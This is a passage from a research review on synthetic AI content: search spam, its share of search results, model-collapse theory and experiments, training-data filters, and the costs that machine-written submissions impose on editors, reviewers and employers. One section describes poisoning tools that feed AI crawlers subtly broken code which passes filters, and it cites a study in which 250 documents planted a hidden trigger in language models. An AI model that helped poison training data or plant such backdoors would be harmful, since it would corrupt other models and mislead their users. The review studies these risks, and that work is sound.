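The models' answers stayed about as accurate even though the search results got worse. Chen and colleagues explain this by looking at individual questions. On questions the models got right, more and more of the top documents repeated the right answer, while on questions they got wrong, their answers gradually pushed the correct human-written documents down the list. Somebody who read only the models' answers would have seen little change, but anyone checking a wrong answer against the search results would have been less likely to find the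 document that corrected it. Yu and colleagues also found stable accuracy, but they report only averages over all the questions, which could hide similar losses.

### Spam on live search engines

People were complaining about search results before chatbots came into use. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint in *Is Google Getting Worse?* with 7,392 queries for product reviews, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top twenty results from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo in August 2022, and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

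They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. The commission gives the site a reason to rank high and recommend products whether or not anyone has tested them. Affiliate links appeared on 29 percent of the pages from Google and 42 percent of those from Bing, but on only 2.35 percent of pages in a large general sample of the web. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text. Some affiliate pages are honest reviews, but when the researchers classified the sites that appeared most often by hand, they labelled 9 percent of those on Google and 23 percent of those on Bing as spam.

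Over the year, Bevendorff and colleagues saw spam sites enter the results, disappear after Google updated its ranking, and often be replaced by new ones. The number of affiliate links on the pages that had the most of them dropped after several of Google's updates, then slowly rose again. On Bing, it fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. By this measure, results had improved somewhat, but the variety of words on each page declined steadily on all three engines, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of quality. Word variety is a rough indicator of quality, because longer pages repeat more words even when they are well written.

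Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that some of the pages were AI-generated but didn't run a detector to check. They first collected search results three months before ChatGPT's release, and those results already contained plenty of spam. Their year of data is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how much spam people could get into search results with little help from chatbots.

### How many machine-written articles reach Google's results

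*How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Graphite's detector classified 14 percent of the English articles and listicles in those results as AI-generated, and 7 percent of those ranked first. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, the share was 18 percent.

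In Graphite's own test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles and missed 0.6 percent of machine-written ones. If we correct for both errors, the share in the results falls to (14 − 4.2) / (99.4 − 4.2), or about 10 percent, and the share in first place to about 3 percent. But Graphite measured the miss rate on articles it generated with GPT-4o, and the detector may miss more text from newer models. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* adds that researchers doubt a definitive count is possible because people now so often write with AI.

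A year earlier, Graphite's *AI Content & Search* reported 12 percent. The two figures don't establish a rise, because Graphite changed detectors in between and, in 2024, excluded about 40 percent of the pages as too ambiguous to classify.

Graphite estimated that about half of new articles were machine-written, far more than the 14 percent in Google's search results. Part of the difference would exist even if Google treated every page alike, because its results include many older articles, few of which are synthetic. Graphite also compared human and machine-written pages that appeared for the same search term, and the human ones ranked significantly higher. This doesn't show that Google recognises machine text, because Visokay and colleagues found less of it on well-linked domains, and links to a page help it rank.

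Bing seems to offer less protection than Google against machine-written content. In He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing, machine-written sites ranked almost as high as other sites. Their share of the results was close to Graphite's figure for Google, but the studies used different queries and detectors, and Graphite counted articles rather than sites.

None of these studies measures whether search as a whole has become worse. The best evidence over time covers one kind of query for one year, and it is mixed, with fewer affiliate links but more repetitive text. We also cannot say how much of any decline is due to AI. Graphite's figures do limit how much direct harm machine-written articles could have done to Google's results by mid-2025. Even if every article its detector flagged had displaced a better one, about one in seven ranked articles would be worse as a result, and about one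 in fourteen of those in first place. The true share is probably smaller, since people wrote some of the flagged articles and some of the machine-written ones may have been better than the ones they replaced.

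## Theory and experiments on training-data contamination

A synthetic page can end up in a model's training set even if no search engine ranks it highly. If that model's users publish its output, a later model learns from that too. In very simple cases, we can calculate exactly what this repeated copying does. Its effect on language models is much less certain, because developers mix new pages with older ones and filter both.

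### Repeated copying in the simplest case

Suppose a researcher has the heights of n adults and wants to generate more heights like them. She fits a normal distribution (the bell curve), which is defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). She then discards the real heights, draws n new ones from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, uses the sample's average as the mean and the average squared distance from it as the variance. That variance comes out slightly too low. If the true variance is σ², the expected squared distance between a height and the true mean is σ². But the sample's average differs a little from the true mean, and the expected squared gap between the two is σ²/n. Measuring from the sample's average removes this gap from the result:

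expected variance after one round = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

Each later sample comes from the last fitted curve, so every round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor:

expected variance after t rounds = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 heights and 50 rounds, the factor is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, so about 40 percent of the variance is lost on average. The centre of the curve also drifts a little in each round. After 50 rounds, its expected squared distance from the true mean is 0.395σ², exactly equal to the average loss of variance. The last sample is therefore too uniform, and its centre is off by about 0.6 standard deviations. A few runs in which the variance grew by chance raise the average, and a typical run keeps only a little over a third of the original variance.

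Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Ott (2025), in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, shows that the researcher can prevent this by keeping her old data or by increasing the sample size fast enough. For example, if the samples contain 100, 400, 900 heights and so on, the maximum-likelihood method loses only 1.6 percent of the expected variance, however long she continues.

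### Why rare cases go first

Narrowing the curve affects extreme heights far more than ordinary ones. If the variance falls to 0.605σ² and the mean stays the same, the share of people more than one original standard deviation from the mean drops from 32 to 20 percent. The share beyond three original standard deviations drops from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 8,700.

The same thing happens with categories. Suppose one document in 100 is about a rare subject, and a developer draws 100 documents at random. The chance that none of them is about that subject is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For a subject with a 10 percent share, the chance is about 0.003 percent. If the next model learns only from this sample, a missing subject can't come back. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues long enough, only one category remains, and that each category's chance of being the one that remains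 equals its original share. The rare subject therefore has a 99 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

A large collection protects common material better than rare material. If a fact appears on only one page of a collection, and we draw a new collection of the same size at random, allowing repeats, the fact has a 37 percent chance of being left out, whether there are a thousand pages or a billion. A language model doesn't copy whole pages like this, and it can often use patterns to reconstruct what it hasn't seen, but it can't reconstruct a birthday or a bibliographic reference that way.

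### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model. They further trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

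They then had this model write a replacement for its training data. For every block of 64 tokens in the original, it wrote the next 64. They trained a new model on the result, had that model write the next replacement, and so on. When they kept no original text, performance dropped, in their words, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by between 20 and 28 points. When they added a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, they found only minor degradation.

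Their sample outputs show the degradation at its worst. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with flawed but relevant sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that repetition might be causing the decline, so they penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

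The experiment's use of beam search to generate text probably made the results worse. Beam search keeps the few most probable continuations at each step instead of choosing partly at random, so it favours common phrasing from the start. Chatbot users usually get text generated with more randomness.

### Keeping the old data

Shumailov and colleagues analysed mathematical examples that use only the newest model's output in each round, as *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) confirms. But publishing new pages doesn't delete the old ones, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two cases, one where new data replaces the old and one where it is added to the old.

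They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. When stories were replaced, sampling words more conservatively made the error rise faster, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

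To explain the result, they used a simpler problem in which the maths is exact. Imagine estimating a formula that predicts house prices from size and age. The first batch of data has real prices, which equal the true formula plus random noise. Each later batch has the same houses with prices from the latest estimated formula, plus fresh noise. Let eᵢ be the error that round i's noise would cause if we fitted a formula to that batch alone. Under replacement, the whole error carries over:

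new formula = old formula + eᵢ

Under accumulation, there are i equal batches by round i. A fit to the first i − 1 gives the old formula, and a fit to the newest gives the old formula plus eᵢ. A fit to all of them is the average:

new formula = [(i − 1) × old formula + (old formula + eᵢ)] / i = old formula + eᵢ/i

The noise from round 3 therefore has only a third of its full effect, and the noise from round 50 a fiftieth. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measure the squared error, so these fractions become 1/9 and 1/2,500. Since the noise in each round is independent, the expected squared errors add up:

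1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

This sum never exceeds 1.645, so the expected error never exceeds 1.645 times that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Under replacement, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which grows without limit.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it, but with a larger synthetic batch each round | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
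| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Unbounded | Unbounded | 1.645 |

The third column describes a developer who discards old data but generates as much new text as the accumulating developer has in total. The error grows much more slowly but still without limit, so the amount of data explains only part of the benefit of accumulation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments also have limits. Their language-model tests used TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so the "real" data were already synthetic. In a test on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

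### A bounded error can still be a loss

A ceiling of 1.645 on the error is reassuring only when compared with unlimited growth. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same number for estimating an average, and points out that using only the first, real batch would give an error of 1. In that problem, the synthetic data make the estimate worse, and anyone who could recognise them should discard them all. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

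The ceiling also assumes that people add nothing after the first round. Amin and colleagues let them contribute a fixed share of each new batch. If no more than half of each batch is synthetic, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, as it would with purely human data, though it may be a few times larger. If three quarters of each batch is synthetic, the error falls in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. When the task is to sort items into two classes, the standard method can stop improving altogether if more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Amin and colleagues prove that other methods would still succeed, but they ignore how much computing those methods need.

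Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculate how quickly fresh data reduce past errors in image generators. If a share α of each round's data is fresh, an error from m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − α)^(2m). With 10 percent fresh data, 12 percent of an error remains after ten rounds, and with 50 percent, about a millionth does. In their simulation with 10 percent fresh data, the generated points scattered increasingly far from the real ones, so collapse doesn't always make outputs more alike.

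Accumulation works only under certain conditions. According to Amin and colleagues, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study accumulation in a broader class of problems, but their main result requires the samples to grow over successive rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites the same work for the point that avoiding collapse depends on regularity conditions, which are assumptions about how well-behaved the statistical problem is. Neither condition is guaranteed on the web.

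Zhang and Chen give an example from genetics, where researchers often have data on thousands of genes from only a few patients. The researchers first select the genes most closely related to the outcome, then fit a model to those. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, the selection can drop genes that matter, and no later fit can recover them. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant genes still score higher than the others in the pooled data. Web filters also select material before training, so they could cause a similar loss, though Zhang and Chen didn't study text.

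### Why a small share might matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data and ask what happens as the mixture becomes very large. With purely real data and a fixed number of variables, the error would fall towards zero. With synthetic data in the mixture, part of it remains:

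remaining error ≈ p² × mismatch

Here p is the synthetic share of the training data, and the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. Larger training sets don't reduce this error unless p also falls towards zero. They call this strong model collapse and warn that a synthetic share as low as 1 percent can cause it.

The warning is less dramatic because the remaining error scales with the square of the synthetic share. If training on only synthetic data would leave an error of 1, a 1 percent share leaves 0.0001 and a 10 percent share leaves 0.01. A developer would notice the error from a 1 percent share only after reducing every other source of error to about the same level. This result is also compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' ceiling, because an error can stay below 1.645 without ever reaching zero.

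The formula also implies that the harm from one innocuous article depends on how much of the collection is already synthetic. Adding an article raises p very slightly, and the resulting increase in p² is proportional to p. The same article therefore does about 20 times as much damage when the collection is 20 percent synthetic as when it is 1 percent synthetic. The first blogger to post a machine-written article on wine stains would do almost no damage, while later bloggers would do more as the synthetic share grew.

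The measured share of synthetic pages on the web can't be put straight into this formula, though, because Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differ from the real distribution as synthetic. That definition would include careless human writing and exclude a perfect imitation. It is unknown how far ordinary chatbot prose differs from the real distribution. They did confirm their theory on a small language model, but the training stories were once again machine-written.

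### Eight meanings of collapse

By 2025, researchers disagreed partly because they used the word "collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are a sharp rise in average error, any rise at all, and a rise without limit. Four others are less varied output, the blurring together of distinct groups, the loss of rare cases, and output unlike anything in the original data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

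Two teams therefore disagreed about the same result. In one experiment on images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who defined collapse as a rise without limit, cited the experiment as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, in which perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, a real loss but not enough to make the model useless.

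Schaeffer and colleagues also object to unrealistic set-ups, above all the assumption that developers discard all earlier data. They expect developers to keep old data, add new data and filter better, so they think a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, but can't say how many or how quickly. Several of these researchers also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their conclusion isn't independent support for those results.

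Their best argument is about timing. In the simplest model with categories, the number of rounds before only one category is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. Public text runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This calculation is of little use for predicting the loss of rare cases, which can disappear in the first round. Some later work still repeats the older claims. Xie and Hu (2026), for example, report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. But a developer who has kept the original data can train another model on it.

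### Synthetic text that developers choose

Synthetic text doesn't always damage models, and developers make some of it on purpose for training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies one round of training on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Most of the benefits came from rephrased text, which a model produces by rewriting existing documents. Synthetic textbook-style text often made the trained model worse, even when natural text made up much of the mixture. The researchers conclude that their results contradict some claims about model collapse. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic text.

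The difference is probably because a rewrite keeps the facts of the original page, whereas text written from a short instruction contains only information already in the model. If so, the wine-stain site is closer to the harmful kind, since its owner supplied only a fabric and a wine. Developers can also discard a batch of their own synthetic text if it lowers test scores.

Most experiments on repeated copying still use models far smaller than commercial ones, because training a large model ten times in a row would cost too much. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) mainly uses models of about 125 million parameters and 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Olmo 3's main training mix is about seven million times as large as that text. We don't know whether collapse at small scale predicts collapse at large scale.

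### What filters catch and miss

Removing synthetic pages before training would avoid the question. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) claims in its title that this works, based on ten rounds with GPT-2 and a model with 360 million parameters. Judging single pages is error-prone, however, and in *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a whole collection instead. They measure how varied its vocabulary is, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much three small language models differ in their estimates of its predictability. They then compare the results with those for a sample of text written before language models became widespread.

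Their tests were small and covered only English. When they trained a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, so they couldn't show that cleaning the text would help. They did find a risk in also removing uncontaminated text, because it was useful human writing.

Filters are hard to test on the web itself because nobody knows which pages are synthetic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, avoided this problem by tracing the output of tools that people use against AI crawlers. Some of these tools lead a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages. Another, called Poison Fountain, provides text and code that reads normally but contains deliberate mistakes. The researchers knew the addresses of three sites that served such material, so they could search for it in public collections. Common Crawl held 564 documents from these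 sites, and FineWeb, a filtered training collection, held one page from a maze.

Zhang and colleagues also ran code from Poison Fountain through a public training-data filter that checks the format of code but not whether it is correct. The filter passed 93.6 percent of the samples, compared with 95.0 percent of real code, although 66.5 percent of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. If the 93.6 and 66.5 percent figures describe the same samples, at least 90 percent of the flawed ones passed.

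These are deliberate attacks, so they don't show how ordinary synthetic articles fare, and 564 documents are a tiny part of an archive with billions of pages. But a small number can still do harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary synthetic articles have no such purpose, but they look competent, as the flawed code did, and that was enough for the code to pass.

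### Whether any deployed model has become worse

The experiments show that contamination can damage models under particular conditions, and the searches of Common Crawl and FineWeb show that some machine-generated text reaches training datasets. But none of these studies identifies a model in public use that got worse because of synthetic text on the web.

Comparing old and new models can't isolate the effect of synthetic pages in the training data, because developers also change the amount of data, the computing power and the later tuning. A proper test would need two models that differ only in their data, one trained on an unaltered web crawl and the other on the same crawl with human pages in place of the synthetic ones. This would be expensive for a large model, and it would require a reliable detector of synthetic text, which nobody has.

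The damage might also not show up in ordinary test scores. Suppose one question in 100 concerns a rare subject, and a model's accuracy on those questions falls from 60 to 30 percent. Its overall score drops by only 0.3 points, and a slight improvement on common subjects would hide that. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence against the gradual loss of rare material, though it is good evidence against a sudden general decline, which users would notice.

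### Who would lose

If contamination did become serious, developers who started early would have what Shumailov and colleagues call a first-mover advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies have already collected plenty of human text. Newcomers can still download Common Crawl's archives from before 2022, but those contain nothing about later events. Newcomers also can't download the records of how people use an established company's products, and Shumailov and colleagues expect data about genuine human interactions to become more valuable.

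Filtering costs money too. Checking the 2.16 billion pages of a single Common Crawl archive would cost about $144 million with Pangram's commercial detector and $430,000 with Binoculars, at the prices He and Govindan give and assuming 15 pages per site. A large company could negotiate a discount or build its own detector, but a university group would probably settle for Binoculars, which is poor at recognising text from the newest models.

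Among users, the losses would fall mainly on people whose language or interests are rare in the training data. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events often matter to marginalised groups, and Schaeffer and colleagues also expect subgroups to bear a disproportionate share of any loss of diversity. Somebody who asks about wine stains in English would hardly notice if a model lost the information from a few thousand pages about them, but somebody who asks about a rare disease in Estonian might depend on a handful of pages.

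Filters would protect these people less well. Visokay and colleagues estimate that deleting every English-only page their detector flags would reduce the synthetic share of such pages from 32.8 to about 12.5 percent. Pages with no English start with a lower share, 17.0 percent, but the detector is only half as good at catching machine text in other languages. Even if it never wrongly flagged a human-written page with no English, the share would fall only to 11.6 percent. Filtering could also remove the work of people who write in two languages, because the detector often mistakes pages that mix English with another language for machine text.

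## Who bears the cost

A company that trains models can at least budget for filtering. Most of the others harmed by synthetic content are editors, reviewers, volunteers and readers, who mostly lose time. Whoever publishes or submits a text pays only to produce it, even though other people then have to check it.

Suppose it costs one cent to generate a short story, and an editor needs ten minutes to reject it. At $30 an hour, the editor's time is worth $5, or 500 times what the sender paid. If the magazine pays $200 for a story, sending one is worthwhile if its chance of acceptance is better than 1 in 20,000. A sender at that break-even point would take up 3,333 hours of editors' time, worth $100,000, for each story sold. If the sender also had to pay the editor's $5, the chance needed to break even would be about 1 in 40.

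Email spam had similar economics. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The true ratio of cost to revenue was probably higher than the 100 to 1 these figures imply, because the cost estimate covers only the United States. A working-paper version put the ratio at three times that of car theft. Filters now spare most people from reading spam, but somebody has to pay for them. Large providers can filter spam at a lower cost per user, which, according to the working paper, helped a few companies dominate email.

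### Why too little checking gets done

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing used to work as a rough filter. A plausible paper took expertise and months of work, so few people produced one without having something to report. AI has weakened that filter. An author also does the work of writing a paper only once, whereas every reviewer and careful reader has to work through the argument again.

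Readers could share the work of checking articles, but each has little reason to start. Suppose checking an article takes ten minutes and would save each of 1,000 readers two minutes. The check would save them 2,000 minutes in total, but the person who does it would save only two, so nobody does it. Economists call such a check a public good.

Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem, because careless authors can keep using worse tools and each new paper needs its own check. The need to check each paper is a weaker objection when the checks are simple. The audits of fabricated citations show that software can look up millions of references, although people still have to confirm the doubtful ones. Ma's argument is stronger for checking whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, because automated checkers still miss many serious errors of this kind.

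### A model with three market failures

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* models three problems. Producers of low-quality content ignore the harm they do to readers and to trust in general. Readers check too little because they aren't paid for the benefit their checking brings to others. The platform earns advertising money from whatever it shows, so it may promote more low-quality content, and remove less of it, than would be best for its users.

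The model's main claim is that cheaper AI increases pollution. It assumes that AI can easily replace skilled workers in low-quality production but works alongside them in high-quality production. When the price of AI falls, the cost of each kind of content falls in proportion to AI's share of it:

percentage fall in cost ≈ AI's share of the cost × percentage fall in AI's price

At the model's baseline settings, AI makes up about 88 percent of the cost of low-quality content and 27 percent of the cost of high-quality content. If AI becomes 10 percent cheaper, low-quality content becomes about 9 percent cheaper and high-quality content about 3 percent cheaper, so producers make more low-quality content.

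This result depends on AI's current limits. If AI also replaced skilled workers in careful research and writing, the cost advantage of low-quality content would shrink. The definition of low quality is a larger problem. In the model, content is low-quality if it may be misleading or false and harms readers, so harm is part of the definition. That fits a fabricated citation, but not an accurate article on wine stains that does harm only because there are 4,999 others.

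There is also only weak support for the model's claim that cheaper AI leaves society worse off. The proof goes from more pollution to lower welfare without weighing the gains from cheaper AI, which saves producers money and makes good content cheaper too. In computer simulations with 20 combinations of settings, the price of AI had a strong negative correlation with pollution (−0.770) but hardly any with welfare (0.167). The welfare correlation accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation and, with 20 results, could easily be chance. The settings are also assumptions rather than estimates from real platforms.

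Using a different model, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) conclude more cautiously in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* that, without adequate regulation, the amount of truthful information may fall and the share of misinformation may rise. In their model, news producers also bear a cost, because AI threatens the income they earn from readers' visits. As a result, there may be less reporting even if nobody publishes more falsehoods.

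### Editors, maintainers and volunteers

In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting submissions because people were sending so many machine-written stories. It reopened the next month and has had to screen for such stories since. If each took ten minutes to screen, 500 a month would take 83 hours, about half of a full-time job, without yielding anything to print. During the closure, honest writers also had one fewer place to send their work.

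The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had a similar problem. They paid people for reporting security flaws until 2026, when they ended this bug bounty after a flood of worthless machine-written reports. The bounty gave people the same incentive as the $200 in the example above, and a security report is harder to reject than a story because dismissing a real flaw may leave users open to attack. Ending the payments removed the reason to send junk, but honest researchers also lost their reward.

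Librarians lose time when people ask them for works that don't exist. Because there is nothing to find, the search ends only when the librarian gives up. She may well spend longest on the most plausible references, especially if a search engine has created an entry for the work from other people's false citations.

Wikipedia's volunteers check doubtful articles in their own time. If 20 volunteers in a small language edition share 400 such articles a month, and each article takes half an hour, each volunteer spends ten hours a month on them. If five volunteers get tired of the work and leave, the other fifteen have more than thirteen hours each, which could drive out a few more.

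The same thing could happen wherever the effort of writing messages once limited their number. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 examples, including insurance claims, grant proposals and freedom of information requests. At one cybersecurity firm, AI cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, but recipients still need as long to read one. Narayanan grades his evidence and warns that some of it comes from companies with something to sell.

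### Peer reviewers

The data are better for scientific publishing than for magazines or libraries. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by 4 to 6 percent a year.

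Editors find it harder to recruit reviewers. In one major submission system, reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024. At those rates, an editor who needs two reviewers would have to send about nine invitations instead of five. However, the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years of data, so reviewers may have accepted about as many as before.

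At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015, too early for AI to have started the decline. But AI probably adds to reviewers' workload. Achim cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI generated 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference, which shifts the burden to authors who wanted a human opinion.

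In Achim's own model, editors can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good the researcher is. Weak researchers used to find ambitious projects hard to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, editors have to demand ever more ambitious work to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and such work takes longer to review. Eventually reviewers run out of time, and editors have to treat strong and weak researchers more alike, so more of the reviewing goes to weak papers. Reviewers who volunteer in order to advance science then see less point in reviewing and withdraw.

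Past that point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may decline. Achim doesn't conclude that society must be worse off, because research has also become easier to produce. If editors could see quality directly, this change would never reduce verified knowledge in the model and could increase it. The harm therefore comes from the difficulty of judging papers quickly rather than from their number alone.

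Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a different model to ask which researchers lose. Each author has a reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, trust it or spend time checking it. If a correct paper is worth 1 to the reader and a false one does 2 units of damage, checking pays when

cost of checking ≤ reputation < 1 − (cost of checking / 2)

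When the cost of checking is 0.2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. As papers multiply, readers' time becomes scarcer, which effectively raises that cost. At a cost of 0.5, they check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75. At two thirds, they check nobody, ignoring authors with reputations below two thirds and believing those above. Unknown authors lose their chance to prove themselves, and readers believe famous authors even when they are wrong.

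There is some evidence that reviewers rely on names in this way. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 percent of reviewers recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65 percent when it listed only the junior co-author.

Kuhle's conclusion reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing. Readers would then check more authors at both ends of the scale. Which effort falls faster is an empirical question that can't be settled with either model, since both take the relative effort as given.

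Readers might try to avoid this burden by asking an AI to summarise the literature. Kuhle considers a summary that reports the majority view. Suppose careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, and a share s of all papers repeats one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, correct papers make up 0.8 × (1 − s) of the total, which is a majority only if s is below 37.5 percent. Above that share, everyone who relies on the summary makes the same mistake. Real AI-written papers don't all agree, so the threshold would be higher in practice.

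### Cover letters

Employers used to be able to tell from a tailored cover letter that the applicant could write and wanted the job enough to spend an hour on it. Economists call this a signal. It works only as long as writing the letter is a burden, and a greater burden for weaker or less interested applicants.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when tailoring a cover letter no longer took effort. In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter to match the job post. The researchers analysed more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They measured tailoring by how much each letter's keywords overlapped with the job post's. Employers couldn't see who had used the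 button.

Letters written with the tool were far better tailored, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers with access to it were about 5 percent more likely to get a callback, in which the employer contacted them for a chat. For those who used it, the estimated gain was 44 percent (Narayanan quotes 51 percent, from an earlier version of the study). Cui and colleagues now call the gain only suggestive, because it could disappear if the callback rates of workers with and without access had already been diverging.

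The evidence that tailoring lost its value as a signal is much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and tailoring no longer predicted job offers at all. Employers who had previously hired on the platform discounted tailoring the most.

Applicants who didn't use the tool lost too. Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored than another was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, the advantage was about 0.3 points for letters written without the tool. An applicant who still spent an hour on each letter gained roughly a third less from that work, because employers couldn't distinguish her letters from those written with the tool. None of the people who used it did anything objectionable, and each of their letters would pass as innocuous. Some of the letters written without the tool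 may have come from ChatGPT, so the figures don't isolate the loss to people who wrote every word themselves.

Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the platform, became 22 percent stronger. This shift helps established workers and hurts newcomers, much as Kuhle's model predicts for science.

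Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the number of interviews, hires or completed jobs. The harm may therefore have been a change in who got the work. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert used data from the same platform to estimate how large such a change could become. In their simulation of a market where employers learn nothing from written applications, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Applications on Freelancer.com were still somewhat informative when Cui and colleagues' data ended.

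Workers sent more than three quarters of the letters written with the tool within a minute of the click, but editing may still help. The same worker was more likely to win a job when he had spent longer editing his letter, although he may have edited more for jobs that suited him.

### Who gains

Screening applicants by their letters was unfair to people who had the right skills but wrote badly. On Freelancer.com, the tool most improved the letters of workers who had previously written the most generic ones. A worker whose letters had been one standard deviation better tailored than average gained less than half as much as the average worker. A programmer who writes in a second language could benefit in the same way, perhaps more than these figures suggest, because the measure counts keywords, not style.

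Not every such gain involves deceiving an employer. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which writing assistance without generative AI helped job seekers find work and left employers no less satisfied. This suggests that employers had been overlooking some good workers because of their poor writing. If employers lose a poor measure of ability, some of the people they misjudged will do better, but Galdin and Silbert's group averages don't identify them.

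Jason Crawford's essay for Roots of Progress defends cheap content in general, though not slop itself, which he regards as a by-product of something better. When things cost less to make, people make many more of them, and the average gets worse because expense no longer stops the bad ones. But lower costs also allow more experiments and more work for small audiences, and they give writers more time to find readers. Crawford's own blog had about 50 subscribers for its first two and a half years and now has more than 50,000. He also points out that twelve publishers rejected *Harry Potter*, so the people who used to select what we read missed good books too.

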